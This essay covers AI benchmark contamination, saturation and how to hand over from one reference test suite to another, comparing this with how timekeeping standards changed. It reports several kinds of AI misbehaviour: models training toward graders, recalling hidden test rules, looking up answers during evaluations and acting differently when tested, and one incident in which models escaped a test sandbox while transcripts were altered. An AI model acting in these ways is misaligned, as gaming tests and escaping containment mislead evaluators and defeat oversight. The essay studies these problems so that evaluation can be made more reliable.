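Even when the tasks, harness, grader and service stay the same, scores can rise because a model has learned the test itself rather than become more capable. Observatories never had this problem with their Riefler clocks, because comparing a clock with the stars did not change how its pendulum swung.

Publishing a benchmark can change the models later tested on it. Its questions end up in the web text that developers collect for training. Developers also advertise their scores, which gives them a reason to train for the test. A model that can search the web may even find the answers while taking it. People soon copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), so a developer can hardly keep every copy out of the training data. A reference suite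 would be more exposed to contamination than most benchmarks, because everyone would use it for years.

### How a model learns a test

Contamination occurs when a model's training data, or sources it can consult during a test, contain the test's tasks or answers. Training data can include a test question word for word (an exact leak) or the same problem in other words (a paraphrased leak). If a model finds an answer on the web during the test, its score is just as misleading, even if its training data were clean.

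Developers can also train a model on new problems that imitate a test's format and marking. This is not strictly contamination, because no test question leaks, but it can raise the model's score more than its ability. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes a possible sign of this in the open-weight model Kimi K3, which often reasoned about a "grader" in tasks that had none. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

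*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies types of contamination by the remedies that fail to stop them. Keeping a test secret prevents only leaks of the questions themselves. Suppose researchers write private questions about genetic diseases from published case reports. A model trained on those reports may draw the responsible gene from its training data instead of working it out, even though nobody has leaked a question.

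### A newly written twin of an old test

The clearest way to measure contamination is to write a new test as similar as possible to the old one and see whether scores fall. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K, a popular set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. For the new test, people wrote 1,205 problems without help from AI.

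Scores would also fall if the new problems were harder, so Zhang and colleagues matched the two sets by the number of steps and the size of the answers. When shown four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier. Two models trained on data that predates GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both sets.

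Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops. The relationship was moderate (r² = 0.36), so memorised questions probably explain only part of the difference. Even Phi-2, which dropped by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems.

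Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that the company had kept the test out of the training data for only its largest model. They suggested instead that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test. A model that can already solve 95% of a test can also gain at most five points from leaked answers. Contamination should therefore distort scores most on tests that are still hard for the models taking them, which are also the most useful for tracking progress.

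### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each, a model must fix a reported fault, and hidden tests check the repair. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after three experts reviewed each task. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

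One reason was faulty tasks. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In one, the hidden tests required a function name that the instructions never mentioned, so many correct repairs would fail. The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If passing them required inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

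The other reason was that models did have inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a setting, edit_only, that was not in the instructions. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added this setting in about version 4.1, and guessed that the hidden tests would check for it. Memory helps more on a faulty task like this one than on a sound one, because programming skill cannot reveal the missing requirement.

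To see how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task, with up to 15 attempts to draw out details. GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview all reproduced specific details of some tasks or their solutions. Given only a task's ID, Gemini produced its description and the original fix. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check for this. The results showed that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores.

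OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder leaks. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. The leading score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the older benchmark "Flawed".

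### Models that recite the test

Base models can reveal exact leaks more directly because they tend to keep writing after answering a question. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models questions from 20 benchmarks and let them continue. It counted another test question as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full with its correct answer and the question was not in the prompt.

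ERNIE-5.5-Flash, from the Chinese company Baidu, recited 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and 80% of GSM8K. It often went through a test in its original order, and it even reproduced the misspelling "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash recited 9% of HumanEval and less than 1% of GSM8K. The researchers then recalculated each model's average score with every leaked question marked wrong:

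| Base model | Average score | Leaked questions marked wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | −1.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 | −1.3 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | −5.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 | −16.6 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. The correction is deliberately harsh because it assumes that a model could not have solved any leaked question without the leak. It gives ERNIE 3.7% on HumanEval, which is surely below its real ability. The last column is therefore an upper limit on what each model gained from the leaks the researchers found. They could not count paraphrased leaks or questions that a model had learned but did not recite.

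For two of the models, even the upper limit of the effect is small, so contamination does not necessarily ruin a score. But the effect varies too much between models for a single correction to work.

Contamination can also change quickly between versions of one model. Schaeffer and Räuker reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro sometimes stated rules from the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench as if they were in its instructions. When a task was edited to contradict such a rule, the model still followed the old one. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated their study, and an AI judge found possible hidden rules in the model's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. Some of these may be good guesses. For example, when one task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, the model listed the vocal ranges that the hidden test used, but music textbooks give similar ranges. It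 is harder to explain as guessing why the model followed a rule that the task contradicted. Any gain from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro on this benchmark may therefore be partly recall.

The same researchers compared programming tasks from DeepSWE with altered versions. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects. On 89 of these tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% when the researchers changed the requirements or starting code, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The drops suggest training aimed at the test, but the altered tasks may also be harder. This comparison had no control for difficulty, whereas Zhang and colleagues could check for it with models too old to have seen GSM8K.

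### Paraphrases that filters miss

Developers usually remove test questions from training data by searching for matching strings of text, which misses reworded problems. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such rewordings in 1% of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, an open model, and in all the data from its later training stages. They found at least one equivalent training example for every problem in the programming benchmark MBPP and for 76% of those in another, CodeForces. Standard filters together would have removed only 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

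Many of these duplicates are probably not copies. One MBPP problem is to write a program that flattens a nested list, a routine exercise that many people must have written about independently. A secret test with the same exercise would have duplicates in the training data too.

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues trained three base models on 10,000 examples, including four paraphrases of each question in one half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. They chose four to match how often they had found duplicates of MBPP problems. On the half they had not paraphrased, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of that difference came from the model trained on clean data getting worse.

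In further experiments, training Olmo 3 on paraphrases of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, barely raised its scores on that benchmark and sometimes lowered them. Training on paraphrases of MBPP problems raised its score on HumanEval as well, from 55% to 67%, so the model may have become better at programming in general. Finding duplicates in the training data is therefore not enough to estimate how far a score is inflated.

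### Answers found during the test

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested agents that search the web before answering. They ran the main one, Tongyi DeepResearch, on six sets of medical questions. For nearly a quarter of the questions from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exams, the agent opened a page that contained the question and its answer. It got about 95% of these right and about 85% of the rest. Excluding the exposed questions would lower its overall score by only about two and a half points, because it could answer most questions anyway.

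Wang and colleagues report that leaks of all kinds raised scores by up to 4%. The 4% figure comes from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, and matches the gap between the overall score (24.8%) and the score on questions for which the search found no sign of the benchmark (20.8%). But the two groups of questions may differ in difficulty, and the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149, which could account for at most two points of the gap.

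Google's Gemini Deep Research opened web pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical exam. It scored 97% without web search and 99% with it, so the leaked answers could not have made much difference to its score.

Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, found few such cases in the logs of past tests at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Agents had succeeded by looking up a solution in at least 0.3% of the logs for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and at least 0.1% of those for SWE-bench Verified. The logs record what an agent looked up but not what it remembered from training, so the SWE-bench Verified figure is compatible with OpenAI's evidence that models had already seen the tasks.

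Angulo and colleagues point out that the makers of a benchmark cannot guarantee that nobody will look up its answers. Whether the answers are exposed may depend on whether a run allows web access, so evaluators have to check the record of each run. That record may also be unreliable. In July 2026, models on a cyber-security test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into outside systems, and investigators found that transcripts had been altered. The developer had deliberately relaxed its safety settings for the test, so the case is weak evidence of how often this happens.

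### Secret tests and renewed tests

A reference suite has to stay the same for years, stay out of the models' training data, and be open to outside inspection. A frozen public benchmark ends up in training data, and the usual remedies either change the test or close it to outside inspection.

Outsiders cannot look for mistakes in secret tasks. This matters because expert review can miss serious faults, as the original review of SWE-bench Verified did. The keepers of a secret suite can let outsiders inspect it later. Zhang and colleagues, for example, promised to publish their arithmetic problems by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Keepers could also publish a checksum of the tasks at the start so that outsiders could later confirm that nobody had changed them.

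A secret test also becomes less secret with use, because an evaluator testing a closed model normally has to send every question to the developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues believed that developers don't usually train on such questions, but held back a few problems in case they were wrong. Evaluators can avoid this risk with an open-weight model by running it on a computer only they control. For a closed model, a trusted party could run the test inside the developer's secure systems, as it could with a private text for measuring pretraining loss.

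Replacing a suite's tasks avoids old leaks. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that three leading models were worse at guessing hidden parts of newly generated problems than of problems from existing benchmarks, which suggests that they had memorised less of the new ones. But new tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones, so evaluators have to link each edition to the last, and every link adds an error. Good replacements also take a lot of work to produce. Zhang and colleagues started with 2,108 problems to get 1,205, and still warned that their set was not identical in difficulty to GSM8K. Developers can also still train for a style of question unless the style changes too.

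### A sealed core and public tasks

Another possibility is to keep some tasks secret and publish the rest. Developers and researchers would use the public tasks every day. Whoever maintains the tasks would run the secret ones on a few important models, perhaps once a year, and compare the results. Metrologists used the old prototype kilogram even less often.

SWE-bench Pro is already structured this way. According to Tessl, a software company, the benchmark's 1,865 tasks come from public, held-out and commercial collections of code. But if the commercial code is harder to work with, models will do worse on it even without leaks. Randomly dividing one pool of tasks would make the parts easier to compare.

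Suppose the keepers write 2,000 tasks and randomly assign 1,000 to the public set and 1,000 to the core. They test one model on both sets before publication and a new model in each of the next two years, using the same harness for both sets each time. The scores are invented.

| Model tested | Public tasks | Sealed core | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 52% | 50% | 2 |
| One year later | 66% | 62% | 4 |
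| Two years later | 80% | 71% | 9 |

No model could have seen the tasks before publication, so the keepers take the first gap to mean that the public tasks happen to be slightly easier. They estimate inflation by subtracting it from later gaps:

inflation = current gap − gap before publication = 9 − 2 = 7 points

Over two years, the public score has risen by 28 points and the core score by 21, so a quarter of the apparent progress, 7 points, is inflation from familiarity with the public tasks. If the errors in the four scores are independent, the inflation estimate has a standard error of about 3 points. The 7 points after two years are therefore fairly clear, but the 2 points after one year could easily be chance. With only 100 tasks in the core, the standard error would be about 7 points, as large as the two-year inflation.

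The calculation assumes that the public tasks would have stayed 2 points easier for models that had never seen them. This is not quite right even in the simplest case, where the advantage stays constant on the log-odds scale that examiners use. An advantage of 2 points at 50% then shrinks to 1.6 points at 71%, which would raise the estimate from 7 points to 7.4. The error could be larger if newer models had improved more at the kinds of task that happened to be in the public set.

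The core tasks must not leak either. If leaks had raised the latest core score by 4 points, the public score would be inflated by 11 points, but the keepers would still estimate 7. They could check for this with a reserve of unused tasks, like the one Zhang and colleagues kept. If a new model does clearly better on the core than on the reserve, after allowing for any difference in difficulty, the core has probably leaked.

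The riskiest assumption is that learning the public tasks helps with the core only by making the model more capable. Experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues show that this assumption can fail badly. When they trained Olmo 3 on exact copies of half of MBPP, its accuracy rose from 46% to 63% on that half but only to 49% on the other, so comparing the halves would have revealed most of the inflation. When they did the same with MuSR, accuracy rose from 66% to 88% on the copied half and to 87% on the other. The gap was less than one point, so the same comparison would have revealed almost none of the inflation.

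A sealed core made of the same kind of task would have missed almost all of that rise. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a related but different benchmark alongside each main one, and treating gains that appear only on the main one as suspect. The second benchmark must not be too hard for the models. For their own check they used MuSR, a set of detective puzzles, but Olmo 3 scored 28% on it, barely above the 24% expected from guessing. Its flat score was therefore only weak evidence that the model's reasoning had not improved.

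## When a scale runs out, and how a standard is replaced

Even if a reference suite stays secret and unchanged for years, models can improve until they solve nearly every task in it. The suite is then saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models. According to Ho and colleagues, most benchmarks saturate within years of their release, and some within months. The people who maintain a suite therefore need a way to move to a harder one while keeping the new scores comparable with the old. Timekeepers made this kind of change several times between 1929 and 1967, altering the length of the second by only a few parts in a hundred million.

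### How precision falls near 100%

Suppose a suite has n tasks of equal difficulty and a model gets a share p of them right. By chance alone, the score has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). To turn this into an error in ability, an evaluator needs to know how quickly the score rises as ability rises. On the S-shaped curve that examiners use, the slope is p(1−p) for each unit of log-odds, which is steepest at 50% and almost flat near 100%. Dividing the score's error by the slope gives the standard error of the ability:

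1 / √(np(1−p))

For a suite of 500 tasks, the formula gives these figures:

| Score | Error of the score (points) | Error of the ability (log-odds) | Tasks needed to match the precision at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 | 0.09 | 500 |
| 80% | 1.8 | 0.11 | 780 |
| 97% | 0.8 | 0.26 | 4,300 |
| 99% | 0.4 | 0.45 | 12,600 |

The percentages are misleading because their error shrinks as the score rises. A score of 97% has an error of 0.8 points, but one more point at that level represents ten times as much ability as at 50%. For a benchmark with a slope of 1, that 0.8-point error equals 0.26 units on Ho and colleagues' scale, or almost six months of progress. A real suite mixes easy and hard tasks, so it loses precision more gradually, but eventually only a handful of its tasks still separate the best models.

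Some of that handful may be faulty. Ho and colleagues note that errors in a benchmark can keep scores below 100% however good the model is. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 3% of tasks, and good models never happen to give the key's wrong answer. A model that would get 95% with a correct key scores 92.2%, and one that would get 99% scores 96.0%. An evaluator who doesn't know about the errors will calculate a gap of 0.72 units between the models, when the true gap is 1.65.

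The usual response is to build a harder test. After leading models passed 90% on MMLU, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a large group of contributors built Humanity's Last Exam because they judged that MMLU no longer allowed informed measurement of the best models (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026).

Clocks never had this problem. They improved between 1904 and 1930, but the day they measured hardly changed. The Bureau of Standards' Riefler was good to about 20 milliseconds a day, and Levine credits the Shortt clock with about one. A frozen suite, by contrast, stays the same while the models it measures improve. A mercury thermometer is a closer parallel, because it stops working at about −39 °C, when the mercury freezes. METR's task set reached a similar limit at about 16 hours.

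### One quantity or many

Mercury freezes at about −39 °C, so colder temperatures need a different thermometer, such as one filled with alcohol, which still measures the same quantity. But when evaluators replace a benchmark with a harder one, the new benchmark may measure a different ability.

This risk is growing because the work that people give to models has changed from answering questions to carrying out long projects alone. Suppose that in one year a model's score for answering questions rises from 80 to 85, and its score for independent work rises from 5 to 40. An index that gives questions nine-tenths of the weight rises 8 points, from 72.5 to 80.5. One that weights the two equally rises 20 points, from 42.5 to 62.5. Neither result is wrong, because the size of the gain depends on the weights. Statisticians who measure inflation face the same choice when they decide whose purchases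 to price.

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluators should define capability before they interpret a score. For a program that detects a rare disease, success is clear, and the measures follow from it. A question in a general benchmark may require memory, language and several kinds of reasoning at once, so a higher score doesn't show which of them has improved.

To show that the choice matters, they analysed one set of results under four theories borrowed from human testing. The results came from seven small open models on eight language tasks, with each task's questions worded in several ways. Averaging the answers and using item response theory generally put the models in the same order. But one Qwen model was equally accurate on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, and item response theory gave it a higher ability on the word-category task, whose questions were harder.

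The other two theories estimate separate skills, and their results differed more. Models did badly at recommending films. Under one theory, only poor social reasoning could explain this, so the models scored low on that skill. The other theory also allowed for gaps in their knowledge of the world, and under it the same evidence gave them a much higher score for social reasoning. Jo and Wilson do not think any of the four theories is best. They want evaluators to state which one they use and to check whether their conclusion holds under another.

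They also answer the objection that developers need simple, quick scores and can tolerate some vagueness. They accept such shortcuts but point out that people later reuse the scores to make claims about general progress, where the hidden assumptions matter. A reference suite exists to support such claims.

Models that do well at one thing tend to do well at most others. Jo and Wilson themselves cite work by Ilić and Gignac suggesting that language models may have a single factor of intelligence. Ho and colleagues gave each model a single capability number, which also predicts many scores fairly well, although they chose it for simplicity and say that capability is not really one-dimensional. If one factor does explain most of the variation, a suite's maintainers could change its tasks almost as freely as astronomers changed stars.

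I doubt that the evidence supports so much freedom, because the data cover several years of models. Height predicts vocabulary well among children aged 4 to 14, since both increase with age, but it predicts very little among ten-year-olds. Nearly every ability of AI models has also improved over the years, so even barely related abilities will correlate across generations. A better test is whether models released at about the same time rank in the same order on very different tasks.

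### Easy questions and freelance projects

Two benchmarks allow a rough version of that test. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) was designed to find easy things that models get wrong. Each of its 544 questions takes most people about a minute, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The writers kept a question only if at least one of the models they tried had failed it, but newer models soon did better, and the top five now get 96% to 98% right on a single try. The people who tried one question from each family averaged 90.8%.

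To leave room for improvement at the top of the scale, Kelly and colleagues changed the scoring instead of the questions. A model passes a family only if it answers each of the four variants correctly four times, or 16 correct answers out of 16. Under this rule, the top five models average 85.8%.

The stricter rule separates models better, but by less than the difference in scores would imply. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on families. The lead is about 4.5 times as large, but its margin of error also grows almost threefold, from 3.0 points to 8.7, if the two models' errors are independent. The rule also changes the measurand from whether a model can answer a question to whether it always does.

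GPT-6.2 Astra passes 92.4% of families. It would pass only about 70% if its mistakes were random, but it tends to fail the same few questions every time. Those repeated failures could come from real weaknesses or faulty questions. Kelly and colleagues had already discarded 115 of 251 families for ambiguity, wrong answers and similar faults. When another AI model reviewed the remaining wrong answers from all 18 models, it flagged only 3% as possibly right. The share could be higher for the best models, which make few mistakes.

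People and models also found different questions hard. Across 19 question types, their accuracy correlated at −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models struggled to count objects and read text in pictures. The question writers looked for questions that models failed, so these are not a fair sample of easy tasks. Kelly and colleagues call the standard of basic reliability "a moving target" and want to keep refreshing the questions. That suits their purpose, but the benchmark can't serve as a fixed reference, because the same method would produce different questions in 2028.

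*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from paid work, using 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Human judges compare an AI agent's finished work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about six. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

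A suite measures ability as imprecisely near 0% as near 100%. With 240 projects, the standard error of the ability is 0.41 at a score of 2.5% and 0.13 at 41.3%, so the start of this rise is much less certain than its end.

Part of the rise also came from better harnesses, since Mazeika and colleagues let each agent use its own. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% that summer with the help of a second agent that inspected the work like a demanding client and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, compared with $50 for the other models. US export controls interrupted the test, so it attempted only 218 of the projects, but it would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the rest. Running a 2025 model with the new harness and budget would show how much they contributed.

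Two models have results on both benchmarks:

| Model | Humanity's First Exam, single tries | Humanity's First Exam, families | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 41.3% |

GPT-6 Astra is better at the easy questions, but Claude Fable 5.2 completes twice as many projects. The projects would seem 4.7 units harder than the questions if an evaluator linked the two benchmarks through GPT-6 Astra's single attempts, but only 3.0 units harder if the link were through Claude Fable 5.2. The difference of 1.7 is more than four times its standard error of about 0.4, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Differences in harnesses and settings may account for part of it. Apart from those effects, no single number for each model can reproduce both results, because the models' order is reversed between the two benchmarks.

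Epoch AI found a different kind of gap when it gave models some of its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report an average of 65% for the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. They suggest that models do better on benchmarks than on real work partly because benchmark makers choose tasks that are easy to grade and set the difficulty by what earlier models could do. In a later round, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), all six models fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its general index.

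### How timekeepers changed standards

In 1929 the Bureau of Standards replaced its Riefler with a Shortt clock as the standard of time interval. That year it also installed four quartz oscillators as the national standard of radio frequency, because broadcasters had trouble keeping their stations on the right frequency, according to NIST.

Radio frequency might look like a new measurand, but it is the number of cycles in a second, so anyone who can measure time can measure it. Hall, Heaton and Lapham (1935), in *The National Primary Standard of Radio Frequency*, describe how the Bureau did so. Each oscillator vibrated about 100,000 times a second and could drive an electric clock, which advanced one second for every 100,000 vibrations. The staff compared such clocks every day with the Naval Observatory's time signals. If a clock gained d seconds in a day, the oscillator's frequency was

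f = 100,000 × (1 + d / 86,400) cycles per second

If a clock driven by the quartz oscillator gained 0.01 seconds a day, the oscillator's frequency was 100,000.0116 hertz. The old time service could therefore calibrate the new standard the same way it had calibrated the Riefler. It had to keep doing so, because the quartz drifted by about one part in ten million a month, enough to change a clock's rate by 8.6 milliseconds a day. The Bureau also recorded the differences between oscillators of separate designs, which revealed sudden changes between the daily checks.

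These changes replaced the clocks but not the definition of the second. But the Shortt clock was steady enough to reveal variations in the length of the day, and Levine sees it as the beginning of the end for purely astronomical time. In 1956 the second was redefined as 1/31,556,925.9747 of the year 1900. *The Evolution of Time Measurement* (Lombardi, 2012) explains that this "ephemeris second" was steadier than the old one but almost impossible to use. Astronomers had to work it out from the Moon's position among the stars, and it took them years to match the precision of the first caesium clock. Lombardi finds it almost ridiculous that anyone adopted it when physicists were already building atomic clocks.

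The ephemeris second was mainly used to set the length of the atomic second that replaced it. From 1955 to 1958, the US Naval Observatory and Britain's National Physical Laboratory measured how many cycles of the radiation absorbed by caesium atoms fit into one ephemeris second. The Observatory had a quartz clock that it corrected with photographs of the Moon, and the British laboratory had a caesium clock. Both timed the same radio signals, so they could compare the clocks across the Atlantic. They calculated the result in four ways to see how much it depended on the choice of data, and published the average, which was 9,192,631,770 cycles, give or take 20.

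An error of 20 cycles would make a clock wrong by about 0.2 milliseconds a day. The caesium clock was already about four times as accurate as that, so most of the uncertainty probably came from the observations of the Moon. In 1967 the measured number became the definition of the second, and it has been exact ever since. The change did not noticeably alter the length of the second.

The atomic second was matched to the ephemeris second, which was slightly shorter than the earlier mean solar second. Atomic clocks therefore run ahead of the Earth's rotation, and timekeepers inserted 24 leap seconds from 1972 to 2008 to let the rotation catch up. Lombardi attributes most of these to the mismatch between the two seconds, and fewer to the gradual slowing of the Earth's rotation. The mismatch does little harm to the record because timekeepers publish every leap second, so anyone can convert between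 atomic time and time adjusted to the Earth's rotation.

The caesium second replaced the ephemeris second smoothly because the two standards ran side by side for three years, and the laboratories measured the difference between them and stated its uncertainty. Both standards also measured the same quantity, an interval of time, and the laboratories kept their comparisons in a form that let them recalculate the result.

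### Handing over to a new AI suite

An old AI test suite and its replacement have to overlap before the old one saturates. Suppose each has 500 tasks, and the new suite is harder by three units of log-odds. The maintainers measure that difference by running the same model on both.

| Score on old suite | Score on new suite | Error of the measured difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.23 |
| 82% | 18% | 0.16 |
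| 97% | 62% | 0.28 |
| 99% | 83% | 0.47 |

The best time to compare the two suites is when models are about as far above the middle of the old suite as they are below the middle of the new one. If the keepers wait until models score 97%, they need about three times as many models for the same precision, and at 99% about eight times as many. The old standard then limits the comparison, however good the new one is, as happened with the Moon and the caesium clock. The keepers therefore have to build the replacement while the old suite still works well, which is when it is hardest to persuade anyone to pay for it.

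The record should include the work as well as the scores. A suite like the Remote Labor Index should keep the files each agent delivered so that they can be regraded, because clients may become more demanding as AI improves. The judges would probably still have to be human. 新智元 reports that an automated judge calibrated on older models gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times the success rate that human judges did.

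Mazeika and colleagues can also extend their scale without new projects. Judges compare the work of two agents, and these comparisons give each agent a rating, with human professionals set at 1,000. Two agents that satisfy every client can still differ in the quality of their work, so the rating can keep rising after the success rate reaches 100%, as long as judges can tell which work is better.

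A new suite that measures something different breaks the condition that the measurand stay the same. The keepers can still run both suites together, calculate an average difference and store every answer. But the difference will depend on which models they used, as it did for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and adding more tasks will not remove that dependence. No formula connects answering easy questions with completing a freelance project in the way that an exact formula connected frequency with time.

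Small changes are harder to notice. If each new suite contains slightly more independent work than the last, every replacement may look acceptable, but after five of them the scale may mostly measure a different ability. The mismatch in the second, the unit of time, arose in a similar way, because the physicists matched each new definition only to the one before it. The people who maintain a suite could guard against this by writing down at the start what it is meant to measure, then checking each replacement against both that description and the previous suite.

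If evaluators want to measure something new, they can build both a harder version of the old suite, which continues its scale, and a separate suite with its own starting point. If older models are still available, running them on the separate suite would extend its record back in time. A safety threshold set on the old scale would still apply only to the old kind of task. Anyone who wanted a threshold for independent work would have to make a new decision about how much of it is dangerous, because that could not be calculated from the old scores.
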